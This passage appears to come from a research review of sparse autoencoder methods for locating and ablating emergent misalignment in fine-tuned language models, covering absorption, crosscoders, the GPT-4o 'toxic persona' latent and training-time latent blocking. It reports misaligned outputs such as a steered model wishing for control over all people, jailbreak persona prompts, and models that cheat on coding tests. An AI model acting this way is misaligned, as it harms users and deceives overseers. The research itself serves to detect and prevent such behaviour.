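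Leask and colleagues found evidence that some latents in real SAEs combine simpler ones by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein", for example, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A latent whose top examples suggest a toxic persona may also be a combination. Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size yields the model's true units, and suggest trying several sizes for a given task. In an ablation study, that means checking whether the result depends on dictionary size.

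### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the latent that carries the missing content may look unrelated. David Chanin and colleagues found it while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letters of words, in *A is for Absorption*. In one SAE for this model, latent 6510 fires on words that start with S, but not on "short". The model can still spell "short", because latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, also supplies its first letter. Latent 1085's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

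Ablating latent 1085 on "short" hurt the model's spelling score far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction and ablated the rest, there was no significant effect. Ablating latent 6510 on "short" subtracts nothing, because its value there is zero.

The penalty on active latents causes this absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is the sum of all latent values. Two separate latents with value 1 each give a penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing along the sum of both directions reconstructs the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by adding the general concept to the specific latent and keeping the general latent inactive. In a small simulation with four known features, an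 SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one feature occurred only together with another.

A fine-tuned trait could easily have this structure. Suppose an SAE has one latent for reckless advice and another for reckless medical advice, and the medical latent has absorbed the general concept on medical questions. Ablating the general latent would make answers about money or driving safer but leave the medical answers unchanged. The overall misalignment rate would fall only partly, and the experimenter might attribute the remaining misalignment to a separate mechanism.

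Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token, so training a bigger SAE will not remove it. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect, so it misses absorption by several latents together.

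When few latents were active per token, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. With more active latents, they fired on more of the right words and more of the wrong ones. Ablating these latents therefore leaves some of the concept behind in a sparser SAE and disturbs unrelated text in a denser one. No SAE's first-letter latents identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe did.

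Their measure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has copied the first letter from the word itself to the position where the model answers, so ablating anything at the word has little effect. A latent for a trait could fail an ablation test in the same way, if the experimenter ablates it at a position after attention has already copied the relevant information elsewhere. *SAEBench* avoids the problem by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, without ablating anything. This works at every layer but doesn't confirm that the model uses the contribution.

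Testing on first letters is convenient because the right answer is always known, but first letters have little in common with a harmful persona. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts. It also measures partial absorption, in which the main latents fire but capture only part of the concept present in the activation. This matters for ablation because a latent can fire on every relevant token and still carry only some of the trait.

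### Ablating one latent or several

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Google's chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character and the personas it can play. In a preliminary check, they ablated single latents that they knew were tied to a behaviour, and the behaviour rarely changed. They give no figures but offer two explanations. Other latents may carry the same content, so the content remains after one latent is removed. The model can also read the same information at several token positions, each with its own active latents, and recover at one position what was removed at another.

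Danilov and colleagues instead steered with each latent's decoder direction, both positively and negatively, at twice the latent's peak activation. They reasoned that adding a signal works no matter how many other latents carry the same content. But steering this strong changes behaviour easily. When they steered with random directions of comparable strength, between 40% and 72% of these, depending on the layer, passed their test for a consistent effect. None of the random directions brought out the assistant character, which supports the paper's claims about latents that did, but steering does not test whether a latent is necessary for the behaviour.

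Ablating several latents together directly addresses the first of their explanations, and Hoang and colleagues report large effects. In one of their tasks, a prompt links sets of trigger words to labels, and Gemma-2-2B has to give the right label when the trigger words appear among unrelated ones. They looked for latents that were active at the last token before the answer on at least 90% of examples, regardless of the particular words, and found nine in one SAE. They tested only examples that the model had answered correctly, and ablating all nine latents at that token cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%.

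As a control, they ablated 20 random sets of nine latents, chosen to fire about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Accuracy stayed at 93.6% on average, so removing nine latents this active is not enough to cause the drop. They also added the reconstruction error back each time, so losing that error does not explain the drop either.

The same experiment gave much weaker results with another type of SAE. ReLU SAEs limit activity by penalizing latent values, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The table gives accuracy after ablating the selected latents, with the average for the matched random sets in brackets.

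| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word that followed a pattern | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Give the label for trigger words | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Complete a made-up rule | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

All three SAEs have about 65,000 latents and take their input from the same layer of the same model. In most tasks, the selection rule picked more latents from the ReLU SAE (for the made-up rules, 78 compared with 22 from the TopK SAE), but ablating them had less effect. An experimenter with only the ReLU SAE would conclude that the model barely depends on this layer for copying.

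These results do not contradict those of Danilov and colleagues, because the two studies used different models, tasks and SAEs and removed different numbers of latents. Hoang and colleagues also had an easier target. The answers in their task are one token long, and they ablated at the position that produces that token, so the model has no later position from which to recover the information. A misaligned answer runs to many tokens, and at each one the model can draw on everything it has read and written so far.

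### Training the SAE again

The latents available for ablation also depend on the random numbers that SAE training starts from, so two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn different latents. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li tested whether an ablation in one SAE has a counterpart in another. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, models that turn images into vectors, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

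Li pairs each latent with one in the second SAE so that the decoder directions match as closely as possible overall. Let $\delta$ be the change in the image model's output when the first latent is ablated, and $\delta'$ the change when its partner is. The pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. The difference between the two effects may then be at most half the size of the original effect. A partner that pushes the output in the same direction but only half as far would just pass.

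At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of 2,560 pairs passed. The share was 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2, where the SAE was half the size. Almost no pairs passed in the controls. For example, none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among the trained latents. Many ablations therefore carry over between SAEs, but the share varies widely, and a latent that works in one SAE can lack an equivalent in another.

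Splitting between the two dictionaries explains few of the failures. If the second SAE had split the missing latents, ablating several of its latents together should reproduce the effect. Li tried adding up to eight latents one at a time, and the number of passing pairs rose by at most five in these settings. A weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE raised the share of passing pairs by only about two percentage points. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs that had matched poorly, and the weighted sum succeeded on at most 11 of them.

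Decoder directions alone cannot predict which ablations will carry over, because the latents must also fire on the same tokens. At the ablated layer itself, the relative error between the two subtractions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the latents' values across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two latents are equally strong ($r = 1$) and point almost the same way ($c = 0.98$), but their firing patterns agree less well ($\rho = 0.85$). The error is then about 0.33, too large to pass. As a check, Li made copies of each SAE with identical decoder directions but shuffled encoders, and none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed.

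Computing a difference-of-means vector involves no random seed, so the same examples always give the same vector, although a different sample would change it. For SAEs, Li cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by groups of latents recur across seeds even where individual latents do not. A group of related latents may be a more stable target than any one of them, but an experimenter who projects out the whole subspace no longer uses the encoder to determine when to subtract.

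### What the reconstruction error contains

Ablating every latent in the dictionary would still leave the reconstruction error in place. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that a linear function of the activation predicts a large fraction of the error vector, and that the tokens a small SAE reconstructs badly tend to be the ones a large SAE reconstructs badly. Much of the error is therefore not random noise, which would do little harm to the test because it would average out between trait-showing and ordinary text.

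Suppose the error on an activation is $\varepsilon(h) = Ah + c + \eta(h)$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix, $c$ a constant vector and $\eta$ the part that no linear function predicts. The error's share of the mean difference is then

$$\Delta\varepsilon = Av + \Delta\eta.$$

Taking the difference of means cancels the constant but not the linear part. If $Av$ is not zero, some of the trait's difference-of-means vector will usually be in the reconstruction error, which latent ablation cannot remove. The matrix $A$ was fit to general text, so it may predict the error less well on a fine-tuned model's answers.

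The part of the reconstruction error that no linear function predicts also raises the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size. It is harder for a second SAE to learn, which suggests that it contains fewer concepts the first SAE had no room for. If so, a larger dictionary would recover some but not all of the missing content. Leask and colleagues saw some of this recovery when they added latents to small SAEs.

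Another way to judge the error is to run the model on reconstructions and measure how much worse it predicts text. Bricken and colleagues did this for the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, in their one-layer model. Replacing the MLP's activations with reconstructions from the SAE with 4,096 latents raised the loss by 21% as much as deleting the MLP's output did, so the SAE preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution. A much larger SAE, with 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty, preserved 94.5%.

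Bricken and colleagues advise caution with these percentages because they expect a long tail of rare features that each explain very little of the loss. A fine-tuned trait could belong to that tail. Harmful advice makes up a small part of ordinary text, so an SAE could miss it entirely and still score well on average. Measuring the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate when it runs on full reconstructions shows more directly how much of the trait the SAE preserves.

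### Using an SAE on a fine-tuned model

Researchers often train an SAE on the original model and then apply it to the fine-tuned one. Using the same SAE keeps the latents comparable, because each has the same encoder and decoder in both models. This approach works well if fine-tuning strengthens something the original model already represented and the SAE has a latent for it. That latent then fires more after fine-tuning, and ablating it removes the increase.

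The SAE may lack such a latent because fine-tuning created a new direction that the original activations never used. Alternatively, the concept could have existed before fine-tuning but appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text for the SAE to learn a latent for it. Leask and colleagues give an example of this, in which a larger SAE had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

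Even a suitable latent can fail to fire. Suppose it fires only when its encoder measures more than 3 units of a concept, so that it stays at zero on irrelevant text. If fine-tuning adds 2 units to every token, the latent still outputs zero on tokens that had none before. Unless other latents capture the shift, it becomes part of the reconstruction error. Later layers receive all 2 units either way. A difference of means between the original and fine-tuned models would include the whole shift, however small it is at each token. Latents are therefore poorly suited to finding traits that consist of a slight, constant change.

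A new SAE trained on the fine-tuned model may learn features that the old one lacked. But its latents will differ from the old ones because of both the random seed and fine-tuning, and comparing the two dictionaries cannot separate these causes.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models at once. For each text, it computes a single list of latent values from the activations of the original model $M$ and the fine-tuned model $M'$, and gives each latent two decoder directions:

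$$h_M(x) \approx b_M + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{M}, \qquad h_{M'}(x) \approx b_{M'} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{M'}.$$

If $d_i^{M}$ is close to zero and $d_i^{M'}$ is not, latent $i$ represents something that appears only after fine-tuning. An experimenter can ablate the latent in the fine-tuned model by subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i^{M'}$. For a latent that both models use, subtracting $f_i(x)\,(d_i^{M'} - d_i^{M})$ removes only the change fine-tuning made to its contribution.

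However, the sparsity penalty can make an old concept look new. Suppose a concept has strength $\alpha$ in the original model and $\beta$ in the fine-tuned model on some token, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strengths $p$ and $q$. If the penalty is $\lambda(p + q)$, training minimizes

$$(\alpha - p)^2 + (\beta - q)^2 + \lambda(p + q),$$

and the best choice is $p = \max(0, \alpha - \lambda/2)$ and $q = \max(0, \beta - \lambda/2)$. If $\alpha$ is below $\lambda/2$ and $\beta$ is above it, the crosscoder sets $p$ to zero. The latent then appears to belong to the fine-tuned model alone, although the original model had a weaker version of the same thing. This would be a serious error in a study of emergent misalignment, where one leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character already present. A crosscoder that limits how many latents are active, instead of penalizing their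 size, does not shrink weak contributions in this way.

Another option is to train an SAE directly on the differences between the two models' activations on the same text:

$$h_{M'}(x) - h_M(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x).$$

A dictionary trained on the difference between the two models' activations uses no latents for content that fine-tuning did not change, and a small constant shift is no longer outweighed by everything else in the activation. If the shift is the same on every token, the bias $b$ can absorb it, so an experimenter has to test the bias as well as the latents. The method requires running both models on every token, because the encoder takes the difference as its input.

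A difference-trained SAE also provides an upper limit for the ablation. Subtracting the bias, all the latents and the error from the fine-tuned model's activation gives exactly $h_M(x)$, the original model's activation. If the fine-tuned model still gives harmful answers with that activation, changes in its later layers must be producing them, and no choice of latents at this layer could have removed the trait completely. If the harmful answers stop, the experimenter can compare the effect of ablating a few latents with that of removing the whole difference.

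Both designs still reward sparse solutions, so neither prevents absorption. A general latent for harmful advice could fail to activate wherever a latent for harmful medical advice activates, even in a dictionary trained only on what fine-tuning changed.

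## Experiments with SAE latents in fine-tuned models

The GPT-4o study by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI is the main experiment on SAE latents and a fine-tuned trait. They trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, before any chat training, because they suspected that the representations behind broad generalization form during pre-training. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 can fire on any one token. They then applied it, without further training, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.

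### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To see which latents fine-tuning had strengthened, Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged each latent's value over all tokens outside the system message and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They repeated this for nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different fields and one on insecure code, and numbered the latents by their average rise, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest.

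Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 top-ranked latents, adding the latent's decoder direction at every token with a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation at that layer. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. They then compared these latents, each at the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effects as the final set.

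This procedure favours latents that can cause misalignment by themselves. The first round of steering would have eliminated any latent that the trait depended on but that had no effect alone. A latent that fired less after fine-tuning would not have reached that round.

### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10, the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest steering effect, although the activations of nine others had risen more. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o towards it, the model answered like a comically evil character. Its response when offered a single wish was "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Steering the misaligned models away from the latent suppressed their misalignment.

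The name "toxic persona" is based on the kinds of text that activate the latent. In pre-training text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Wang and colleagues checked this with 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A random persona jailbreak had a higher peak activation than a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than a random jailbreak of another type 93% of the time.

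The latent's average rise in activation over the 44 questions also perfectly distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones across the fields that Wang and colleagues examined, and even one question was usually enough to tell them apart. In another experiment, they varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

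The early rise could make the latent useful as a warning sign, but it also shows that the latent can be more active than usual without any measurable misalignment. Two other results support this. GPT-4o models that had learned to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, yet the latent was more active in them than in a control model. When Wang and colleagues retrained an insecure-code model on correct health advice, misalignment fell to 0.5%, but the latent did not return to its original level. Misalignment may appear only once the latent passes some threshold, or it may require other changes as well. The latent's average value is not enough to tell which.

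After a few steps of training on answers written by people, GPT-4o models gave some answers that the grader counted as misaligned, even though the toxic persona latent (#10) was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because the answers were less malicious and often close to incoherent. A grader's misalignment rate can therefore combine two phenomena, and ablating the latent might affect only one of them.

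To find out why fine-tuning strengthens this latent, Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards it and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning data. Predictions improved on all the incorrect-advice datasets and worsened on almost all the correct-advice ones. Training on bad advice therefore directly rewards higher activity in the latent, even with no other change to the model. The persona also includes many behaviours absent from the training examples, which would explain how a narrow dataset can have a broad effect.

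### Several latents for one trait

Many of the other latents in the final set relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 fires on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, latent #31 on satire in reported speech, latent #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, and latent #340 on ironic descriptions of what not to do. Their decoder directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but different enough that Wang and colleagues do not treat them as one concept.

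This could be a case of feature splitting, but steering with different latents also produces different behaviour. The toxic persona latent makes the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate on facts, whereas latent #31 causes factual errors. Latent #55 has the most influence on how often answers are satirical or absurd. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activate this latent more and give absurd answers more often than models trained on subtly wrong advice, though that comparison used only one training run per dataset.

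Wang and colleagues measured how often each misaligned model gave each type of harmful answer. No model's pattern matched the pattern produced by any single latent, so emergent misalignment in GPT-4o seems to be a mixture of several latents' effects, in proportions that depend on the training data. Ablating one latent would probably reduce some types of harmful answer more than others, which a single overall misalignment rate would not show.

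The method of removal also matters because the sarcasm latents have overlapping directions. Projecting out the direction of #89 would also remove part of what #31 and #55 contribute, so an experimenter could mistakenly attribute the combined effect of several latents to #89 alone.

### What negative steering leaves open

Wang and colleagues tested causation in the misaligned models with negative steering rather than ablation. For each latent, they reported the result at the strongest negative steering, down to −0.75, that kept incoherence at or below 10%. This measures how much misalignment steering against the latent can suppress, not how much the latent was causing.

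Steering subtracts a fixed amount, which could be much larger than the amount the latent had added. If the toxic persona latent contributes a vector one-twentieth as long as a typical activation, steering at −0.4 subtracts eight times that contribution.

The experiments therefore provide good evidence that the latents are sufficient for misalignment in the original model, and weaker evidence that they are necessary for it in the misaligned models. They don't show how much misalignment would remain if the toxic persona latent were set to zero or to its level before fine-tuning, or whether the ten latents together account for the whole trait.

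Wang and colleagues were nevertheless more optimistic about SAEs. They write that the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test, and that they made progress faster with it than with simpler methods of finding directions in a model's activations. This is their experience rather than the result of a controlled comparison, but it makes sense, because the ranking gave them many separate directions, each with example texts that suggested a meaning, while a difference of means gives a single direction with no label.

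They also call their case relatively easy. They knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that elicited it, and could detect it with an automatic grader. The fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained on the base model still suited the fine-tuned one, but longer fine-tuning might require a crosscoder. The change they were looking for was also probably among the largest that fine-tuning had made.

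They relaxed one of these conditions by ranking the latents on the fine-tuning examples instead of the evaluation questions. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came between 45th and 73rd, so someone reading the top 100 could have found all four without knowing about the misalignment. Two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

### Replications in open-weight models

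In May 2025, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program ran a similar study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and compared them with the originals on medical questions. They computed the between-model difference of means, $d_{\text{model}}$, at the last token before the answer. They then compared this vector with each of an SAE's 131,072 decoder directions by cosine similarity and examined the 200 latents with the highest values.

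The replication thus started from a mean difference and used the SAE to interpret it. If the decoder directions have length 1, the similarity is proportional to

$$d_{\text{model}} \cdot d_i = \Delta f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta f_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i) + \Delta\varepsilon \cdot d_i,$$

where $\Delta$ now stands for the fine-tuned model's average minus the original's. Only the first term is the change in latent $i$ itself. A latent can reach the top 200 because related latents fire more, or because the reconstruction error has shifted in its direction. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by $\Delta f_i$, which leaves those other terms out.

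The results were similar despite this difference. In Llama, one latent fired on jailbreaks in which the user asks for an evil character, and steering with it produced plans for destruction. Another fired on descriptions of emotional manipulation. Qwen had latents for cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm. The activation of many of these latents also rose, though by less, when the model was trained on good medical advice, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the harmful content.

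The SAE's training data also mattered. The SAEs used for the main results were trained on a mixture of about 70% pre-training text and 30% chats, with a small amount of misaligned data. In a preliminary comparison, SAEs trained on pre-training text yielded far fewer latents related to misalignment than SAEs trained on chats. Wang and colleagues found such latents with an SAE trained only on pre-training text, but its dictionary was about 16 times as large.

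The replication also included an ablation test, which the GPT-4o study lacked. The researchers chose ten latents related to misalignment in each model and set them to zero at a single layer, layer 11 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. They then sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions. The misalignment rate fell considerably and the answers stayed coherent, so these latents had contributed to some of the harmful answers. The remaining misalignment could come from other latents, other layers or the reconstruction error, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

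*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four models by adding Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, to cancel out the effects of medical or legal training itself. Misalignment rates after fine-tuning on bad data ranged from 17% to 35%. In all four models, latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active. The earlier replication had also found three of the four Llama latents that could induce misalignment.

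Vetter and colleagues then steered the well-behaved models with about 30 hand-picked latents per model. One in five latents induced misalignment, and all of those were at middle layers. The strongest, a latent in Gemma 3 for harmful jailbreak characters, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with the 35% that fine-tuning had produced in that model. A latent's rank by rise in activation did not predict how well it worked for steering.

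As a control, they steered with 50 latents chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened most. In the three models tested this way, the random latents produced average misalignment rates of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the hand-picked ones. Adding a direction therefore doesn't make a model misaligned just because fine-tuning strengthened it.

The reverse test gave less uniform results. Steering away from one Gemma 2 latent, which fires on megalomaniacal declarations, brought misalignment close to 1% regardless of the field the model had been trained in. But steering away from the latents that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to re-align those models across fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that negative steering works best when a latent's effect matches the mechanism behind that model's misalignment.

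*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, describes a similar asymmetry. Its main misalignment latent strongly induced misalignment when added to the original model, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect. One would expect this if several components were each sufficient to produce harmful answers. The asymmetry also means that a latent's score for inducing misalignment is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

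### Latents that fine-tuning weakens

All the latents discussed so far became more active after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up by one of the GPT-4o study's authors, examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell the most. It uses the same SAE and steering strength of 0.4, but steers the misaligned models towards each latent to test whether restoring its activity also restores good behaviour.

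Steering towards several of these latents re-aligned the models. The most effective was #−1, whose activity had fallen more than any other latent's. Steering towards it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, while the other re-aligning latents all made answers less coherent. In chats, latent #−1 fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and no other latent is more active on that token. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent. Most of the other strongly re-aligning latents relate to answering questions or giving advice.

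When OpenAI suppressed these latents in the original model, many produced little misalignment. In contrast, activating the toxic persona latents in the original model caused misalignment, and suppressing them in misaligned models reduced it. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic persona latents as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protective features. On this account, a model becomes strongly misaligned only when the toxic persona is active and the assistant persona is weakened, or at least is more misaligned when both are true.

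However, a push of 0.4 towards a helpful assistant might override a harmful persona even if the loss of the assistant latent did not contribute to the misalignment. A closer test would be to raise the latent only to its level in the original model and check whether that is enough to override the persona.

Ablation cannot detect the part of a trait that comes from latents silenced by fine-tuning, because a silent latent leaves nothing to subtract. An experimenter could ablate every latent in the dictionary, one at a time, and miss the loss. If a protective latent still fires weakly, ablating it removes the remaining protection and may make the model worse.

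A signed difference of means does include the loss. Suppose a toxic persona latent and an assistant latent have perpendicular decoder directions of length 1, $d_p$ and $d_a$. In the original model their average values are 0 and 3, and after fine-tuning they are 4 and 0. If nothing else has changed, the between-model difference is

$$v = 4\,d_p - 3\,d_a, \qquad \|v\| = 5.$$

The second term records the loss. The table shows how different interventions change the fine-tuned model's average activation.

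| Intervention on the fine-tuned model | Toxic persona | Assistant persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Ablate the toxic persona latent | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Directional ablation of $v$ to zero | 1.44 | 1.92 |
| Affine ablation of $v$ to the original level | 0 | 3 |

Latent ablation removes the toxic persona but does not restore the assistant persona. Directional ablation restores about two thirds of the assistant persona but leaves about a third of the toxic one. Only affine ablation, which returns the component along $v$ to its average in the original model, returns both personas to their original levels. Directional ablation would give the same average values, 1.44 and 1.92, if applied to the original model, so it would add some toxic persona to a model that had none.

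A vector can thus contain a loss that ablating the vector does not repair. This is clearest when the trait consists only of a loss, with $v = -3\,d_a$. The fine-tuned model's average component along $v$ is already zero, so directional ablation does not change the average. Subtracting $v$ or using affine ablation would restore the missing 3 units. An experimenter can also restore losses in latents by setting them to their values in the original model instead of to zero. The failure to repair losses therefore comes from ablating to zero rather than from SAEs themselves.

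Researchers still dispute whether emergent misalignment is partly a loss of assistant features. Vetter and colleagues studied open-weight models and found the same pattern as OpenAI. Latents for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity had become less active, and steering towards such latents could substantially reduce misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and attributes their broad misalignment to a stronger persona direction rather than an erosion of alignment, by which it means a drift back towards the base model. A model could lose some assistant features without becoming more like the base model overall, so the two findings are compatible. Loss alone is not the main driver on either account, since suppressing the assistant latents in the original GPT-4o had little effect.

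### Blocking latents during training

Steering and ablation act on a model that already has the trait. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested whether the trait would form if training could not strengthen the latents that control it. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE for layer 20 of its 32 layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered with each of the 250 latents that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most in a model trained on bad financial advice. They then selected 20 that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

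They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty. Let $K^+$ be the selected latents that had risen and $K^-$ those that had fallen. With $z_k$ for a latent's value in the model under training and $z_k^{0}$ for its value in a frozen copy of the original, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{0})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{0} - z_k)^2\Big].$$

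Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the average runs over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the direction associated with misalignment. Unlike ablation to zero, it uses the latent's activation in the original model as its reference, so it can prevent decreases as well as increases.

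Without the penalty, 40% of the answers to 29 held-out questions were misaligned. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the rate was 21%, and coherence barely changed. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six fields at $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%.

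Performance on the training task means giving the bad advice the model was trained to give. The blocked models still did this almost as well as before, but their harmful answers to unrelated questions mostly disappeared. The broad trait therefore depends more on the selected latents than the narrow habit does.

The choice of latents mattered. Penalizing 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 whose activations changed most, without using steering to test their effects, reduced it only partly. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied how many of their 20 latents they penalized, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The three latents added just before the drop had little effect when penalized alone, so the result depended on blocking enough latents together rather than on any single one.

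They also tried penalizing only the rises or only the falls. Both versions were weaker than the full penalty, and randomly swapping which latents counted as risen and which as fallen weakened it too. This is better evidence than OpenAI's steering result that the falls contribute to emergent misalignment, because the penalty only held the latents near their original levels and did not push them past those levels.

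All these results come from a single pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, it was back to about 32%. The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so the selected latents had not become active again on the training text. They could still have changed on the evaluation questions, which the penalty does not cover.

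Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The latents might have changed their meaning during training, the layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce the trait by themselves, or the model might have started using other directions at layer 20 or earlier. They think the first is unlikely, because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. To test the second, they froze all the layers after layer 20, and misalignment still returned.

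The strongest evidence came from replacing the misaligned model's layer-20 activation with the original model's at each newly generated token, then letting the later layers run as usual. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and a 2% refusal rate. The harmful answers therefore depended on something in the layer-20 activation, even though the penalty had held the 20 selected latents down during training. Because the replacement covers the whole activation, this content could lie in other latents or in the reconstruction error.

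At least some of the misalignment that returned was in other latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found 20 latents at the same layer that could still induce and reduce it. Their average steering score was 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained again with 100 latents drawn from both searches, misalignment stayed consistently lower over repeated passes than it had with the original 20.

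## How the choice of latents changes the result

Ustaomeroglu and Qu prevented more misalignment by penalizing latents they had tested by steering than by penalizing those whose activations had changed most. Ablation depends on the choice of latents in the same way. If a trait survives an ablation, the SAE's latents may not capture it, or the experimenter may have ablated the wrong ones.

Testing every latent is impractical, because each test requires a fresh set of answers and a large SAE has millions of latents. Researchers therefore rank the latents by a score that takes little compute, and intervene only on those near the top.

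### Scores for ranking latents

The simplest score is $\Delta f_i$, the difference in a latent's mean activation between two groups of responses. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's responses before and after fine-tuning, but an experimenter with only one model can compare trait-showing responses with ordinary ones. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation within the two groups gives Cohen's $d$, which is larger for latents that separate the groups consistently. Other scores compare how often a latent fires in each group, or measure how much information its activation gives about the behaviour.

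A different approach is to compare directions. If $w$ holds the weights of a probe for the trait, or is a difference-of-means vector, the score is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{d_i \cdot w}{\|d_i\|\,\|w\|}.$$

This score doesn't depend on how strongly the latent fires, so a latent that is silent on all the relevant text can come first.

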